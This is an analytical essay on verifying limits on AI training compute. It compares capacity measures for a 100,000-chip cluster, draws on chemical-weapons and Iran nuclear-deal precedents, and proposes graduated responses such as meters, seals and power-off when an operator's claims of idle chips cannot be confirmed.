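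A plant that makes nothing still has a capacity. The definition on OMB.report exempts a plant from the rules on production facilities if its capacity for certain chemicals is below one tonne, regardless of how much it makes. The OPCW rules also require states that are destroying weapons plants to submit an annual plan of the capacity they will destroy and an annual report of the capacity they have destroyed. For the chemical industry's permitted activities, the Convention uses output instead, and it defines production separately as the formation of a chemical through a reaction.

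The chemical definition is closest to achievable throughput, because it relies on a demonstration under good conditions instead of a theoretical maximum. It is harder to apply to chips. The operator's cluster could have done 4.3×10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 56% MFU, about the best that a training run on H100s reached in the earlier comparison. At 24% MFU, the rate for "the process it actually uses", it could have done 1.8×10²⁶. A verifier should use the 4.3×10²⁶ figure, because an AI company can install new software overnight, while a chemical company usually has to change its equipment to raise a plant's capacity much.

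Uranium enrichment is a closer parallel to idle chips. Enrichment plants use centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. If an operator reports running a plant at half capacity, it could have used the other half to enrich undeclared uranium, and the accounts for the declared uranium would still balance. Inspectors therefore also make short-notice visits to the centrifuge halls and take swipe samples that can reveal undeclared enrichment.

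The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited the machines as well. Iran then had about 19,000 centrifuges installed, of which only around half were enriching uranium, and the deal covered the idle ones too. It limited Iran's main plant, Natanz, to 5,060 centrifuges of the oldest type for ten years and moved surplus machines into storage under the International Atomic Energy Agency's monitoring. American officials defended these limits by saying that the deal lengthened breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year.

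The deal also capped Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium at 300 kg, because a larger stock shortens the time needed to reach weapons grade. Partly trained models shorten breakout time in a similar way. An operator that has legally trained a model with 9×10²⁴ operations needs only another 10²⁴ to reach 10²⁵, which would take the cluster six hours instead of the 2.6 days needed for the full run. A verifier who calculates breakout time from chips alone would miss this. Scher and colleagues address part of the problem with a separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training of models that existed before the agreement.

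Engineers know fairly well how much enrichment each type of centrifuge can do, but published MFU averages for AI clusters range from about 11% to 56%. Breakout time is therefore harder to estimate from a chip count than from a centrifuge count.

### Achievable throughput as a compromise

Like installed capacity, achievable throughput doesn't depend on claims of poor software, but it doesn't require assuming that chips can run at their theoretical peak. Its main weakness is that somebody has to choose the model FLOP utilization (MFU).

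Operators would prefer a low assumed MFU and their rivals a high one, so a neutral technical body is the obvious choice to set it. Scher and colleagues propose such a body for their treaty. Its director could make immediate thirty-day changes to thresholds if waiting posed a security risk, but the United States and China could each veto a permanent change. If the assumed MFU went through the same process, either country could block any revision that hurt it, and the figure would tend to stay where negotiators had set it. If they had chosen 45% and the best operators later reached 55%, a cluster like the one in the example could do about 0.8×10²⁶ more operations each quarter than the verifier assumed.

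A rule would avoid some of these votes. For example, the treaty could set the assumed MFU at the best result anyone has reached on the same type of chip in a supervised test, and update it once a year. The chemical definition uses a theoretical figure where no test result exists. Under a similar rule, a cluster whose operator refused a test would be counted at peak. Operators might still run a test badly on purpose, so using the best result anywhere is safer than using each operator's own.

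Annual updates should be frequent enough for the MFU, but the limit itself may need faster revision. Raising MFU from 45% to 50% increases the work a cluster can do by 11%, while a year of the algorithmic trend that Scher and colleagues cite would have the same effect as tripling the size of every cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect thresholds to fall over time, partly because of algorithmic progress and partly because better hardware and new training methods let smaller facilities do the same amount of computation.

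The EU's experience suggests that official thresholds can change a lot in a short time. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a working paper from earlier that year proposed 10²² operations as an indication that a model counts as general-purpose. WilmerHale gives the level in the final guidelines as 10²³. Orrick expects further changes as the technology develops.

Engineers need time to learn how to use a new chip, so a test in its first months would probably produce a low MFU. A verifier who relied on that figure would underestimate what the cluster could achieve until the figure was updated. It would be safer to use the older chip's MFU until the new chip's MFU exceeds it, though this may be temporarily unfair to the first buyers.

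Lower precision can make a cluster's size a poor guide to how soon it could reach a training limit. Scher and colleagues count a training run's operations in the format used or as the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so each FP8 operation counts in full. At an H100's FP8 peak, the ceiling for the operator's cluster would double to about 1.5×10²⁷ operations over 90 days. But their unit for cluster size, the H100-equivalent, adjusts for the number of bits, so the cluster would still count as 100,000 H100-equivalents. As chips support shorter formats, the same number of H100-equivalents could reach a training limit sooner. The assumed MFU should also differ by format, because memory and networks don't speed up when the arithmetic does, so an FP8 job may spend more of its time waiting.

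### The 100,000-chip cluster under each measure

The speed limits in the two proposals with a ban at 10²⁷ operations allow a direct comparison. The table applies each to the operator's cluster, using its average speed over the 90 days where the measure is work done:

| Measure | Operations in 90 days | Operations a second | Compared with a limit of 10¹⁹ | Compared with a limit of 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
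| Installed capacity in FP8 | 15.4×10²⁶ | 19.8×10¹⁹ | 20 times | 198% |
| Installed capacity in BF16 | 7.7×10²⁶ | 9.9×10¹⁹ | 10 times | 99% |
| Achievable throughput at 45% | 3.5×10²⁶ | 4.5×10¹⁹ | 4.5 times | 45% |
| Achieved throughput | 1.0×10²⁶ | 1.3×10¹⁹ | 1.3 times | 13% |

At the higher limit, the cluster complies under every measure except the FP8 count. Measured by installed capacity in BF16, it is 1% below the limit, so adding 1,200 chips would put it in violation, even though it used only 13% of what the limit allows. If a treaty gave a speed without a number format, the two sides would be left to dispute which row applies.

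At the lower limit, the cluster is in violation under every measure, but the remedies are very different. The operator could keep about 10,100 chips if the treaty counted installed capacity, and about 22,500 if it counted achievable throughput. If the treaty counted achieved throughput, the operator could keep all 100,000 chips by doing about a quarter less work, and could still finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in 2.6 days.

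None of the operator's three explanations changes the result under installed capacity, but all three do under achieved throughput, so the verifier has to check each one. Under achievable throughput, the claim of inefficiency no longer matters, but the negotiators must decide whether to deduct chips that can't run. Leaving out the 10,000 chips in crates and the 8,000 without cooling would lower the cluster's figure from 3.5×10²⁶ to 2.8×10²⁶ operations. Deducting the crated chips is reasonable if inspectors have sealed the crates and would know within days if someone broke a seal. Deducting the chips without cooling makes less sense, because a contractor could connect new chillers while the inspectors were away.

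An agreement can also use different measures for different purposes. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity large enough for a violation must be under control, which concerns who gets inspected, not who has broken the rules. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, whether inspectors monitor a cluster depends on its size, while whether the operator has broken the ban depends on the operations in a training run. The draft also lets the treaty's governing council cap the world's annual production of AI chips, so that no state can stockpile them and then withdraw. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips as well, which they say could force a state to spend a decade or more rebuilding its supply. They decided that the extra time was not clearly worth losing the chips' useful services, because they think inspectors can monitor how the chips are used.

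The choice depends on the monitoring. If the verifier has had meters and fingerprints in place from the first day, it can count only the work done and let the operator keep its idle chips, accepting a breakout time of a few days. If it has only the operator's records, it can't measure achieved throughput, and can defend only the number of chips and an estimate of what they could have done.

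## Choosing a response to what stays unexplained

With only records and inspections, the verifier in the worked example still has 99.5 million chip-hours in doubt, or 46% of the cluster's total. Both a cheating operator and an honest one whose agreement never required meters would leave a gap like that, so the verifier has to respond without knowing which it faces.

Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous findings in order of severity, from a request for clarification to a precautionary shutdown. Their list covers violations of every kind. For a cluster that reports low utilization, the verifier can take more specific steps, starting with those that burden the operator least.

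### From a letter to an inspection

A letter can clear up mistakes in any of the three claims. For example, the operator may have measured its MFU against the FP8 peak, or counted restarts as downtime when its MFU already included them. The reply can't prove that a claim is true. Baker and colleagues cite an arms-control study that recommends a permanent commission of experts from the parties to settle misunderstandings promptly.

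If the answers don't settle the matter, the verifier can ask for a benchmark on the operator's own machines. It supplies a standard training program, chooses the servers at random and watches the run. The result bears on all three claims:

- If the program runs at normal speed, the operator can't blame slow jobs on its chips or network.
- If a server listed as broken completes the run, it was fit to work that day.
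- If the 8,000 chips that supposedly lack cooling can run alongside all the others without overheating, the cooling exists.

A poor result proves much less, because an operator can slow its machines by lowering their power limits. Both sides should agree on the procedure before the agreement starts. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set the same deadline for a procedure to measure centrifuge performance (UN Security Council, 2015).

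Re-running sampled workloads tests only the claim of inefficiency, and it works best if the operator filed fingerprints of its code. If each re-run takes two hours on 6,000 chips, 300 re-runs would use 3.6 million chip-hours, or 3% of what the declared jobs used. The 18,800 chips the operator describes as free could do this in eight days. Cutting the share of segments that could be false without being noticed from 1% to 0.1% would take about 3,000 re-runs and 30% of the declared chip-hours, which no operator would accept.

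Closer metering in the next period can settle whether chips are idle from then on. Of the 36,800 idle chips, 26,800 are installed, and about 150 panel meters would cover those if the operator groups them together. The meters may also give some evidence about earlier periods. If an operator has reported 40% of its chips idle for a year and starts using them in the week the meters arrive, the verifier should ask what changed.

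On-site inspections are most useful for checking claims that chips are out of service or still in crates, because inspectors can see a dead server or an unopened box. Inspectors can learn little this way about what a working chip did last month. The Iran deal required access to suspicious locations within 24 days, according to a summary from Senator Manchin's office. Iran agreed to access as often as daily at its declared enrichment plant at Natanz. A declared cluster also needs daily access, because the chips in the worked example could do 10²⁵ operations nine times over in 24 days.

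If doubts remain, Baker and colleagues would let more people read the operator's declarations, starting with the operator's relevant employees, who may already have access through a whistleblower program. Eventually the verifier might read the code, which would give up the secrecy that the rest of the system protects.

### Turning a claim about the past into a commitment

Some chip-hours will stay in doubt whatever the verifier does, because nobody measured them. The verifier can still prevent the same doubt next quarter. If the operator says it had no work for 36,800 chips, the verifier can ask it to keep those chips out of use until it has work for them.

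The operator would list the chips by serial number and switch them off. The verifier would then seal their power connections and network cables, check that the meters read close to zero, and visit at random times. The Iran deal allowed electronic seals that report their status, so inspectors could learn of a broken seal before their next visit.

A seal is simpler evidence than a power reading because inspectors don't have to estimate how much work a chip could do on a given number of watts. In April 2022 the IAEA checked machines for making centrifuge parts that Iran had moved to Natanz, and reported that they were still under its seal and "therefore, were not operating" (The Algemeiner, *Iran Moves Machines for Making Centrifuge Parts to Natanz*, 2022).

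In the worked example, sealing all 36,800 chips would cut the next quarter's ceiling from 216 million chip-hours to 137 million. The verifier would no longer have to judge whether those chips were idle.

The operator's answer to the request is also evidence of whether it is cheating. An honest operator with a real surplus gives up little by agreeing, while a cheating one loses the chips that were running its hidden job. A refusal is weaker evidence, since an honest operator may want its chips back at short notice.

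Sealing does much less against an open breakout. At 45% MFU, the cluster could do 10²⁵ operations in 3.5 days with the 18,800 ready chips running and in 4.7 days without them. An operator that has decided to leave the agreement can break the seals, so their value against breakout is the warning they give.

### The power-off clause in the MIRI draft

Article VII of the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) lets the treaty's technical body monitor chips with inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and re-runs. If the body decides that these methods can't give "sufficient assurance" that hardware is free of prohibited work, the operator must power the hardware off. Inspectors or another approved method must then continually verify that it stays off.

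For the clause to apply, the verifier only has to conclude that it can't tell whether the operator cheated, which is usually the case with claims of idle capacity. The companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has nearly the same clause, but with an international agency as the verifier.

The draft doesn't define "sufficient assurance", and the clause would be severe if the verifier applied it to everything it doubted. In the worked example, about 56 million of the chip-hours in doubt come from jobs that may have run inefficiently. That is the work of about 26,000 chips, but nobody can identify which ones. To be sure of catching them, the verifier would have to switch off all 55,200 busy chips and every service they run. Power-off suits chips that the operator calls surplus, but for inefficient jobs it makes more sense to require fingerprints and meters from the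 next quarter on.

Article VII also allows milder restrictions. The verifier may limit the bandwidth between chips, because training with current methods needs much faster connections than inference does. An operator that wants its idle chips ready for users could keep them on with slow network links. The chips could then answer requests but would be impractical for a large training run.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat power-off, and ultimately shutting down a whole facility, as the fallback that still works when monitoring leaves doubt. An operator can cut power to every chip in a facility from a single point. Their analysis covers only the technical side and omits the legal and commercial obstacles, which are likely to be the main ones.

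### What Iran did with its surplus centrifuges

The Iran deal is the closest precedent for taking working machines out of use without destroying them. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* reports that Iran removed about 10,000 surplus centrifuges of its oldest type and 1,000 that were more advanced at Natanz.

The deal used three degrees of removal, and each has a rough equivalent for chips:

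| What Iran agreed to do | Rough equivalent for chips | How soon the operator could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave two linked groups of centrifuges installed but not spinning | Switch servers off in their racks | Within hours |
| Move surplus machines, pipework and motor controls to a monitored hall | Store the servers along with their network switches | Probably weeks |
| Take the rotors out of one group and fill its pipes with epoxy resin | Remove the chips and ruin their connectors | Months, with new parts |

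Storing the supporting equipment matters because machines restart much faster if their pipes and controls are still in place. The same is true of chips, so a warehouse of H100s is less of a concern if the switches and cables that connect them are also under seal.

Iran could take machines out of storage only to replace failed ones of the same type, one for one, and only after the IAEA had confirmed each failure. A similar rule would help test an operator's claim of breakdowns. The operator could take a spare from the sealed store each time it showed inspectors a broken chip, which would give it a reason to report real failures without letting it benefit from inventing them.

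The arrangement lasted only as long as Iran cooperated. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to abandon its commitments a year later. IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that Iran stopped carrying out its commitments altogether in February 2021 and removed the equipment the agency used to monitor the deal in June 2022. The agency lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making and holding, and says it will never be able to restore that knowledge. By June 2025 Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed, about as many as before the deal.

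A verifier that loses access to sealed chips would be in the same position. It should count them as available from the last day it confirmed the seals, even if the operator later lets it back in and the seals look intact.

### Who has to prove what

No cluster accounts for all its time, so even honest operators would fail if they had to prove that every unused chip-hour was idle. But the operator controls most of the evidence, so if the verifier had to prove that a hidden job ran, a careful cheat would never face consequences.

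A fair rule could require stronger evidence for more serious consequences. The verifier should need positive evidence, such as a meter reading that contradicts the log, to accuse the operator of a violation. A gap that the operator hasn't explained should be enough to require meters or to keep surplus chips switched off. The MIRI clause works this way.

The response should also depend on what the agreement required beforehand. If it required meters from the first day and the operator's meters failed, doubt about those hours should count against the operator. If it never mentioned meters, the operator has broken no rule by lacking them. Baker and colleagues add that a refusal to cooperate could count as evidence of a violation, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation, or as a breach in itself.

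The Iran deal put a heavy burden on the accused. After a party complained to the Security Council of serious non-performance, the Council had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the relief from sanctions, or the old sanctions returned. A permanent member could therefore bring them back alone by vetoing the resolution. Such a rule deters cheating, but it also lets a single government that suspects cheating end the arrangement, and a rival state might refuse to sign an AI agreement on those terms.

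### When the same claim comes back

Suppose, for illustration, that an honest operator would report a gap this large in 20% of quarters and a cheating operator in 80%. Each such report would then multiply the odds of cheating by four. A verifier that initially put the probability of cheating at 5% would raise it to 17% after one report, 46% after two, 77% after three and 93% after four.

That calculation assumes that each quarter's gap has a separate cause. If a late substation left chips without power all year, the four reports describe one event, and the later three add almost no new evidence. The verifier should therefore ask what the operator has done about the cause since the last report. Startup problems at a new cluster should fade, and chips in crates should eventually be installed in a building. An operator that still cites such problems after they should have been resolved is more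 suspicious than one that cites a cause that naturally lasts.

The operator also misses out on more rent the longer the chips sit idle. At the rents estimated for Colossus 1, it would have lost $0.8 billion to $1 billion after a year. A company might not get round to renting out its chips in the first quarter, but by the fourth it should have sold them, rented them out or put them to use.

The agreement could specify the responses in advance. A first claim with good records might lead only to meters, a second to seals, and a third to monitored storage. An honest operator could then plan for each stage, and neither side would have to take the next step as an insult.

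Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, so that an operator can't get away with a serious violation by splitting it into several ambiguous ones. If the verifier thinks each of five findings has a 20% chance of being a real violation, it could impose a fifth of the full penalty for each, or a 20% chance of the full penalty. Honest operators would sometimes be penalized too, so the verifier should first take the steps that might clear them.

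### What it costs to act on a doubt

In extreme cases, Baker and colleagues would let a verifier demand that an operator turn off some or all of its clusters during an investigation. A shutdown would guarantee that no violation continues on the declared chips, but they warn that the economic cost could be high.

At Colossus 1 rents, the 55,200 busy chips in the worked example would earn roughly $3.4 million to $4.1 million a day, so a two-week shutdown could cost around $50 million, not counting the harm to people who rely on the services. Switching off the 18,800 chips that the operator says had no work would cost it almost no current income.

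A verifier should switch off disputed idle chips before arguing about them, because disputes are slow. Under the Iran deal, the parties could spend 35 days on a complaint before it went to the Security Council. In that time, 18,800 H100s at 45% MFU could perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

Investigations also take up the operator's staff time and reveal some of its confidential information. Baker and colleagues see one advantage in this, since operators will keep better records to avoid investigations. But a verifier that investigates every small gap will run short of staff and exhaust the other side's patience.

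Monitoring is cheap by comparison. The IAEA estimated the annual cost of verifying Iran's commitments under the deal, together with a related inspection agreement, at €10.4 million.

### The operator's objections

The most serious objection to sealing is that an operator serving users needs spare chips for busy hours, and sealed chips can't handle a sudden rush of requests. If the busiest hour needed only 4,000 of the 6,000 reserve chips, those could stay on under a meter, and the operator could seal the other 2,000. The operator should also be free to break a seal in an emergency if it reports this at once and counts the chips as in use from that moment. The 14 days' notice that Scher and colleagues propose for moving chips would be too slow for a surge in demand, although their draft makes exceptions for safety and security emergencies.

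Secrecy is a weaker objection to sealing than to the other steps, because an idle server is not running a job and the operator can remove its disks before inspectors arrive. Re-runs and code reviews expose much more. Baker and colleagues point out that even a test that returns a few kilobytes instead of a yes or no could leak an algorithm. Inspectors who come to seal servers at a military site may still learn things by walking through it. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive facilities, and the Iran deal let Iran propose other ways to resolve a concern about an undeclared site. The verifier should accept an alternative if it resolves the same question.

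The operator may also say that restarting thousands of servers is unsafe, because parts can fail as they heat up and a sudden rise in demand can strain the power supply. The operator can reduce both risks by restarting the servers in small groups and testing each group. If it still objects, it can leave the chips on with no program loaded, which costs little in electricity. A sealed meter would then have to show that each chip stayed near 72 W.

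### Responses for the 100,000-chip cluster

If one of the operator's three claims is implausible given its details and the evidence, the verifier should usually take more measurements. If two are implausible, the verifier should go straight to an inspection, because a hidden job could use the chip-hours that both claims cover.

| Claim | Version | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs ran inefficiently | Plausible: pretraining at 36%, reinforcement learning and inference at 12% | Fingerprints, re-runs and power readings all match | Accept for this quarter only |
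| Jobs ran inefficiently | Implausible: 24% for every type of job | No fingerprints, and the same code reaches 40% in a re-run | Credit the jobs at 40%, which leaves 48 million chip-hours unexplained; require fingerprints and server meters |
| Chips were out of service | Plausible: repairs took 48 days because spare parts were scarce | The vendor confirms the delays, and 50 sampled servers are all faulty | Accept, and replace broken chips one for one from the sealed store |
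| Chips were out of service | Implausible: 1,000 servers, spread evenly, with identical repair times | Few replaced parts, and sampled servers pass the benchmark | Put all 17 million chip-hours back in doubt, and treat the false list as a violation |
| Chips had no work | Plausible: 18,000 chips in crates or without cooling, the rest on but unused | Intact seals, cooling equipment ratings, and meters near 72 W per chip | Accept; keep the crates sealed, and seal the other idle chips until there is work for them |
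| Chips had no work | Implausible: 18,800 ready chips free for a third quarter while the operator buys more | Long job queues, no attempt to rent the chips out, and no meters | Treat 41 million chip-hours as possibly used; switch the chips off now and move them to monitored storage |
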